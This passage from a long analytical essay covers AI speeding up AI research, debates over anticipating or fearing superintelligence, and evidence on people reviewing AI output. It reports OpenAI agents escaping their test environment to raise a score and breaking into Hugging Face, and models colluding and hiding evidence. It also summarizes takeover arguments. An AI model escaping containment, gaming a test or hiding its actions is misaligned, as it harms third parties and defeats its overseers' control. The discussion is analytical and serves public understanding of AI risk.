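One reply is that people change how they work. A researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now run far more. In the Cobb-Douglas model, which is common in economics, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If the two matter equally, output is the square root of their product, so eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa (2026) found that several standard models all implied a researcher speedup of more than 2, assuming the new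 code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption is doubtful because AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be.

The other reply is that AI can speed up the rest of the work too, and agents that monitor training runs already do some of it. If the five days of other work shrink to 2.5, the whole project takes about 3.1 days and output rises to 3.2 times its original level. Doubling the speed of the slow half saves more time than making coding instantaneous. The bottleneck objection is therefore strong when AI only writes code, but it weakens with each additional task AI takes over.

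### Whether computing power limits experiments

AI cannot speed up every part of research in this way, because testing a new training method takes chips as well as labor. Cotra uses this to argue that if overall progress has doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. AI improves through bigger training runs and better methods. If each used to provide half the progress, and training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a Cobb-Douglas model where labor and chips for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same chips takes nine times as much labor.

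The same assumptions give very different answers across METR's range:

| Overall speedup | Part due to AI (80%) | Speedup needed in methods | Speedup needed in labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

Cotra's own estimate is about ten, partly because the easy discoveries are now running out faster. If it is right, researchers could be many times faster while the company's progress only doubles. Her estimate is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match isn't strong confirmation, because hers rests on rough assumptions and the poll figure comes from emoji responses.

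Chips may also be harder to replace with labor than Cotra's model assumes. If labor and chips combine the way coding and other work did in the ten-day project, ten times as much labor with the same chips would multiply research output by 1.8, and unlimited labor would only double it. METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with that limit because it requires methods to improve 2.4 times as fast. The low end of METR's range, an overall speedup of 1.3, is well within it because it requires methods to improve only 1.5 times as fast. The low end is therefore consistent with Erdil's doubts about an explosion without more chips, but the central estimate is evidence against the strictest version of those doubts.

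Companies can ease the limit by designing smaller experiments or using AI to run each one more efficiently, though methods that work only at large scale will still need large runs. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would do most to settle this dispute.

### What would settle it

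A second independent team could read the unredacted evidence under a promise of secrecy and make its own estimate of AI's share. If that team also estimated about 80% without knowing METR's answer, the figure would be much easier to trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

Controlled trials would provide better evidence about causes. A company could randomly assign some projects the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, then separately give extra chips to some projects in each group. Comparing the results would show how much AI helps and whether a shortage of computing power is slowing researchers down. Few companies racing their rivals will want to slow down any of their projects, and staff used to the best model may object. Public contests are a cheaper alternative. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to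 separate human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can check the results, though a small model may not reveal much about the largest ones.

METR could also repeat its assessment every few months, at Anthropic and elsewhere, using harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the current ones. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the current rate, and OpenAI's should not speed up a second time unless a new training method explains it. If AI is driving progress, Anthropic's scores should rise faster and faster as models improve, and OpenAI's should start to accelerate too.

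In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes testing for full automation by asking how much the leading company would slow down if it fired its entire technical staff. If its progress fell by less than 25%, AI would be doing the research. No company will try that, but one could let agents run a small research area without people for three months and compare the results with those of a similar area where people stayed.

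## Should society anticipate superintelligent systems or fear them?

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, so society may have little time to decide how to respond to superintelligence. Many people who build AI say we should expect it, prepare for it and look forward to what it brings. Others think fear is reasonable and want companies to slow down or stop. Some critics say both sides neglect the harm AI does now.

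### The argument for anticipation

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff toward superintelligence had begun and would improve people's lives enormously. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought people would adapt as they had before, suggesting that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs.

Dario Amodei described the gains in more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also argued that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

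Tony Prescott, a robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind* that people will always use better AI to improve themselves. A hostile AI would have to outwit people working with loyal AI, and he thought this combination would beat either people or AI alone.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

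1. Superintelligent systems are coming.
2. They will bring large gains in health, science and wealth.
3. People have adapted to powerful technologies before.
4. Fear leads to paralysis or bad policy.
5. Society should therefore prepare for these systems rather than fear them.

Altman and Amodei both attach conditions. Altman wrote that developers should solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Amodei has since called for the industry to slow down.

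### Is it coming anyway?

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years don't show that it is inevitable. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development much. Governments and companies could decide to slow it, so anyone who argues against a slowdown because superintelligence "is coming anyway" is assuming that they won't.

No single company can stop the race to build superintelligent systems. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows down alone could lose to a less careful rival. If they all reason this way, they all keep racing, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but were concerned about whether an international agreement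 was feasible.

Governments can change those incentives, and many people in the industry now want them to. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means limiting how fast AI's abilities grow so that safeguards can keep up. Amodei called for pacing in September, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Amodei has since written a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197*. President Trump has resisted slowing down because he worries that China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

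The AI Futures Project thinks people could delay superintelligence until 2040 but not forever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This is the easiest version of the premise to defend and a good reason to prepare, but it leaves open whether society has two years to do so or fourteen.

Believing that AI is inevitable may also make people less willing to slow it down. In a University College London survey of AI researchers, those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development, according to Tech Brew (2025). Enthusiasm for AI could explain both opinions, but a company also has little reason to stop if it believes its rivals never will.

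### How much the gains depend on speed

Most people who want to slow AI development accept that the gains could be large. *Pacing the Frontier* opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future". People disagree about how much society would lose by waiting. The loss may be limited, since AI well short of superintelligence can already prove famous theorems, and new medicines will still need years of trials however clever their designer is.

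People who favor rapid development reply that more capable AI would help researchers build better safety tools, and that early limits would let less careful rivals take the lead. The argument about safety tools is good as long as people can check the AI's work, but it becomes circular if they have to trust a system's own research on how to make that system trustworthy.

### Whether people can adapt as they did before

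People have usually adapted to new technology by trial and error. Cars killed people for decades before seat belts became standard. Society could learn this way because each accident was small and because cars did not adapt to get around new rules. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims could anticipate its makers' corrections, and its first serious failure might be so severe that nobody would be able to learn from it.

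The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any AI catastrophe killed 10% of the world's population. One such warning came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

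That was a real response, though OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra by early September. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic to join METR, points out that outsiders learned of the attack only because the agents reached the public internet. People can't adapt to failures they never hear about. When Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the years to 2035, only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI.

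Gradual progress would help but would not remove the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that if AI's abilities grow faster than people's means of controlling it, the gap between them widens even without a sudden jump in either. A widening gap doesn't prove that control will fail, because the safeguards may have started much stronger than necessary.

### Whether a superintelligent system could be a partner

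Prescott argues that people can use "loyal" AI to defeat a hostile system, but developers can't yet guarantee that their AI will be loyal. They reward a model for how it behaves in training, and they can't be sure from this how it will behave in situations they never tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a higher score, much as they had been rewarded for doing in training, but they did it in a way nobody wanted.

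Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Josh Engels, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind for METR, told reporters that AI seems to be getting less aligned over time. Yicai lists recent cases in which models colluded with one another and hid evidence of what they had done. Collusion is a particular problem for Prescott's argument, because he counts on some AI systems to resist others. But many of the worrying cases came from stress tests that researchers had designed to provoke bad behavior.

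People can still work well with current systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, is very worried about future models but has said that "the risk from present models is low", Common Dreams reports. If he is right, a good experience with today's AI is weak evidence that a far more capable system would be safe to work with.

### Whether fear does harm

Fear can lead to bad policy. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, largely because of public fear of accidents, while still burning coal, which does far more damage to people's health than nuclear power.

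But fear of AI doesn't seem to have stopped the public from using it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Either people can fear a technology and still use it, or many of them didn't mean their answer about extinction very seriously.

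The public's policy preferences are also fairly moderate. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

A more realistic danger is that governments will write rules in a hurry after an accident, which is a reason to work them out beforehand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares such work to giving a car pedals and sensors, so that the industry can slow down or change course in a crisis (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*). According to an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research center at Elon University, resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Retraining workers, for example, prepares them for a world in which people still control AI, but it does nothing to keep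 AI under control.

### The case for stopping or slowing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone:

1. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, so nobody knows what aims it ends up with.
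2. Those aims will differ from the intended ones. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so a superintelligence would take what people need to live.
4. People would lose the conflict. Someone who plays Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict who will win.

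Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one try, because a mistake becomes fatal once a system is strong enough to defeat people. They want an international ban on building such systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't read a model's aims from its parameters, but their certainty about what follows is harder to justify. A system could care about people imperfectly and still leave them alive, and developers can correct many faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correction that works on a weak system may fail on one that could win a conflict with people. Nobody can test this safely, so neither side should be very sure of the result.

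The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A person could sign this without believing that disaster is certain, or even likely.

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They warn that if a system with the wrong aims took over AI research, it would be designing its own successors. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, in which case racing ahead would not secure much of a lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

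### Estimates of extinction risk

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Other researchers then came forward with their own estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* They are much higher than earlier group estimates:

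| Who | Estimate | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (median) | 0.38% | By 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey (median) | 5% | Includes permanent and severe loss of human power |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period given |
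| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These estimates aren't all directly comparable. Williams's estimate applies only if nobody intervenes. If he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. Engels's estimate of more than 20% is for losing control of AI, which might not kill everyone.

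The groups also differ in ways that affect their answers. People who work on AI safety often chose the job because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a poor record of predicting AI benchmark results, but their low estimate could still be right. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the 2023 survey's questions were loaded. No one can check any of these estimates against past cases, so the differences between them mostly reflect how convincing people find arguments like Yudkowsky and Soares's.

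Even the lower estimates are alarming. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A 3% chance would be too high for any other industry.

Optimists and pessimists agree that faster AI progress increases the risk, and both groups explained that it would give society less time to adapt. Expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study imply that a deadly AI catastrophe is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. A deliberate slowdown might reduce the risk by less than this difference suggests, because rapid progress also means more powerful AI, and a slowdown would only postpone some of that danger.

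### What AI researchers want

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Because this figure combines two very different policies, it does not show that most want to stop. Someone who wants a slightly slower pace may strongly oppose a ban.

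Researchers seem to have become more cautious. In the older UCL survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, Tech Brew reports. Opposing top speed is a weaker position than wanting to slow down, yet fewer people took it. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how large the shift was. Another problem is the low response rates, about 4% for UCL's survey and 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

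### The view that present harms come first

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) rejects the choice between apocalypse and redemption, arguing that it distracts from data centers and the use of AI in war while technology executives grow very rich. Some critics also suspect companies of talking about doom to advertise how powerful their products are. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain why researchers like Coxon would give up their jobs.

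The UCL team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers were very different from the headlines about extinction. But this question doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still name disinformation, which is already happening.

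Most of the evidence suggests that concern about existential risk doesn't crowd out concern about AI's immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers.

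The two concerns can also support the same policies. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post responding to a January 2022 news article, Bengio dismissed precise dates for superintelligence as unscientific. He still wanted governments to start regulating AI right away, because killer drones and biased decisions were already doing harm and nobody knew how fast the technology would advance. Lawmakers have limited time, but a rule for the largest models won't fix a biased hiring program, so there is reason to pass more than one kind of law. The need for different laws doesn't make people any more or less likely to lose control of AI.

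### Differences of tone and differences of substance

People often feel both hope and fear about superhuman AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 68.3% thought good outcomes from it were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, according to DailyAI. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Some of the difference in tone comes from professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting between safety researchers and academics. The academics disliked speculating because earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. Yet when asked, some academics say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, and then carry on as before.

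Whether anyone could enforce a pause is a difference of substance. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare several policies. It calculates the chance of a global catastrophe for two assumptions about how long an AI takeoff lasts at full speed:

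| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps racing | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone and works on safety, starting at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Everyone pauses for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Everyone pauses for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are more useful for comparing policies than as forecasts. In the model, even a pause by one company helps a great deal, but only because the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Today's leaders have no such margin, since the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic score about the same on Epoch AI's index. An agreement also gets harder to maintain over time. After two years of compliance, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six, so inspectors would have to detect cheating about twice as fast.

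Competition with China is the main argument against pausing AI development, but even people who work in national security have doubts about racing. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at least as high as the maximum they would accept for the sake of American leadership.

The harm from delay is easier to estimate. About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is more than even Amodei predicts. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If Hubinger's figure of 10% is right, the delay has to remove only about a thirteenth of the risk. A one-year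 delay could not be worth it at the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, because the entire risk is below the threshold. But if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths in its first year, the threshold falls to 0.075 points, and the delay could be worth it even at 0.38% if it removed a fifth of the risk.

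## What happens when people work with stronger systems

People who advise working alongside superintelligent systems often assume that a person and an AI together will do better than the AI alone. Prescott relies on this assumption when he expects people with loyal AI to defeat a hostile one. Chess players were the first to test the idea, and it held true for a while.

### Chess teams of people and programs

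In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov began promoting games in which each player could consult a computer. A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 let people and programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with their own programs. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer, according to *AI in Chess* (2026). *AI in Chess* dates the era of human-computer teams from 1998 to about 2014.

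Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that people on human-computer chess teams usually helped by deciding which program to follow when two gave conflicting advice, not by finding better moves themselves. Programs then became so strong that this no longer helped. Choosing between programs became useful again later, when their designs differed greatly, but by then another program made the choice.

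In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program they like. A forum post on Lichess, a free chess site, reports that the world championship that began in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no wins. This suggests that the people added little, since players who could improve on their programs' choices should occasionally beat those who couldn't. It doesn't prove that they added nothing, because two perfect players might draw every game.

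### When a reviewer improves the result

A similar problem can arise in any job where a person reviews an AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer fixes half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 45, so the team gets 905 right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 5 and spoils about 50, which lowers accuracy from 99% to about 94.6%.

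In general, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, the team's accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. The reviewer helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *as*, or equivalently, if *a* is less than *f*/(*f* + *s*). The reviewer above helps only if the AI's accuracy is below 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

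| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with this reviewer | Most correct answers a reviewer who fixes half the errors can spoil without doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 0.5% |

The formula doesn't include the reviewer's own accuracy at the task. A reviewer who would do much worse than the AI when working alone can still help, as long as they overrule it only with good reason.

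The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer spoils about ten correct answers for each wrong one they fix, so review is still worthwhile if missing an error does more than ten times as much harm as overriding a correct answer. That could easily be true of a command to shut down a power station, but is unlikely for a routine insurance claim.

### What experiments have found

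Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

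The result depended heavily on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
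| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI. If so, people will become worse at supervising AI as it pulls further ahead of them.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations fell 0.27 short when people had to choose among fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 results for creative tasks, that gain could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the difference is that in creative tasks the person can supply an idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice.

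Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's language models. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

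Only 171 of those results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not that they add anything to what the AI could do alone. Teams in which the person and the AI divided the work did better than teams in which both did all of it, though this is only a correlation. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

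The best-known workplace experiment did not test AI working alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025, randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, for a day of developing product ideas for their own business units. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. On average, adding a second person improved the solutions very little once someone had AI. Pairs with AI did produce more of the very best solutions, with about 15% of theirs reaching the top tenth, compared with about 6% for people working alone without AI.

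Each participant or pair first wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while those with AI did so only about 37% of the time. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The AI users still ended up with better solutions because their initial ideas were better, but they were worse at choosing among them, which was the part of the work the person was supposed to contribute.

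### How doctors use an AI's advice

Medical experiments can show in more detail where teams go wrong, because researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians each answer 16 written questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

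This was a large improvement for the physicians, but the AI alone would have done better. The published counts imply it was right in about 87.5% of cases. The physicians' final answers were right in 34% of the cases the AI got wrong, and wrong in 10% of the cases it got right. By the formula above, reviewers with those rates improve on an AI's accuracy only if it is below about 76%.

The AI was Llama-4 Scout, which is far from the best model available. GPT-5 scored 93% with the same system on the larger pool of questions. If the physicians had treated GPT-5's answers the same way, they would have scored about 86%, seven points below GPT-5.

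Sources made the physicians' trust in the AI more useful but also riskier. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. A source can be about the right disease without supporting the claim. There were only 48 such cases, and the researchers didn't vary the sources at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

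Following an AI when it is wrong is called overreliance, and training people to understand AI doesn't seem to prevent it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomized trial published in 2026 in which incorrect AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had 20 hours of training in how AI works. Better AI may make the problem worse, because careful checking usually finds nothing when errors are rare, and people stop doing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

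A team whose reviewer always defers to the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. An organization that counts on human review may not notice that the reviewer isn't improving the AI's decisions.

Amoei and colleagues argue that a second opinion is useful only if the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The AI alone would make 75 mistakes, while someone who always knew which of the two to believe would make only 15. But the AI is right in 80 of the 140 cases in which exactly one is wrong, so whoever settles these disagreements has to choose correctly more than 57% of the time to do better than the AI alone. A coin toss would produce 85 mistakes in all.

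They recommend that doctors record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, that the AI also answer independently, and that a second doctor settle any disagreement. In another 2026 trial they cite, an AI that answered after the doctor repeated all of the doctor's suggested diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. This advice should keep the two opinions separate, but it requires a doctor to work through every case, which gives up most of the time AI could save. The doctor and AI together may still not outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors in that trial did better with AI than with conventional resources, whichever answered first, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

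### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The most widely cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterward.

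The study compared 1,443 procedures but did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. It also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI:

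| Colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it, but didn't learn anything lasting. The two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, and its margin of error for experienced doctors just excludes a decline as steep as the one in the Polish study. It is therefore reasonable to worry that doctors who use AI will lose skill in colonoscopy, but this hasn't been established. Neither study tested what happens to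 people's reasoning or writing when they hand most of that work to AI for years.

### How young mathematicians see their prospects

Experiments that last an hour or a day also can't show how people feel about building a career beside a stronger system. Mathematicians are among the first to experience this. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions and published the results on October 29, 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

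*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of young mathematicians surveyed had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% had become more likely. AI had made 77% feel less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated. Another 2026 report, Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, adds that 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job. AI had led 81% to consider changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to.

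Many of them use AI anyway. Of those who described how they use it, 85% use it to search the literature and 54% to prove specific results. Yet 55% dislike using it for research, and 31% like it. A Chinese report on the survey, 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), says about 17% of respondents pay $200 a month for the most capable version of ChatGPT, mostly out of fear of falling behind. Some have stopped talking about unfinished work because a colleague might use AI to solve the problem first.

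The survey was voluntary, and people who were upset had more reason to respond. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, from new graduate students to famous professors, and was surprised that many were optimistic. But the largest results came after those interviews, and a professor with a permanent job has less to lose than a student looking for one. Even if the survey overstates the discouragement, it shows that AI can make people more productive and still make them want to leave.

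### Roles that don't depend on being better

Some roles, such as deciding what to aim for, may stay with people for reasons other than skill. An AI may be better than any engineer at planning a road, but the people who live nearby still have to decide whether they want one. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what goals research should pursue.

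*Mathematics of the Future*, by the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), lists understanding, judgment, vision and communication among the roles for people. AI could eventually surpass people at judgment and at explaining mathematics. Understanding is a safer role, because people who want to understand a proof must still do so themselves, even if a machine already does. To encourage understanding, Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

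Another role for people is bearing responsibility. Patients can sue a doctor and voters can remove an official, but nobody can punish a program in a way that matters to it. Yet a responsible person who reviews every decision may make the results worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends giving authority to whoever has demonstrated competence while keeping people accountable, instead of keeping a person "ceremonially" involved. A hospital could, for example, make a named doctor answerable for choosing an AI, limiting what it may do and auditing a sample of its decisions, without requiring the doctor to review each one.

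People also know things that an AI doesn't. A visiting nurse may notice that a patient has stopped taking a medicine because the bottle is too hard to open. Telling the AI this improves its advice, even if the AI knows more medicine than the nurse. This role will shrink as sensors and records give AI more of this information, but much of what people know about one another never reaches a computer.

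Finally, people often want to deal with another person. Chess players, for example, still want human opponents, and someone who is dying may want a friend nearby, however comforting a chatbot is. How far this preference extends to ordinary work is less clear. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people working alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than people working in pairs without it. But they had used the AI for only one day, and novelty may explain some of its appeal.

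## Ways to prepare, and which hold up whatever the date

How well a measure works often depends on when superhuman AI arrives. A training course that takes five years to pay for itself is a poor investment if AI takes over the new job in two. Other measures, such as making companies report accidents, are worth having even if AI never surpasses the best people.

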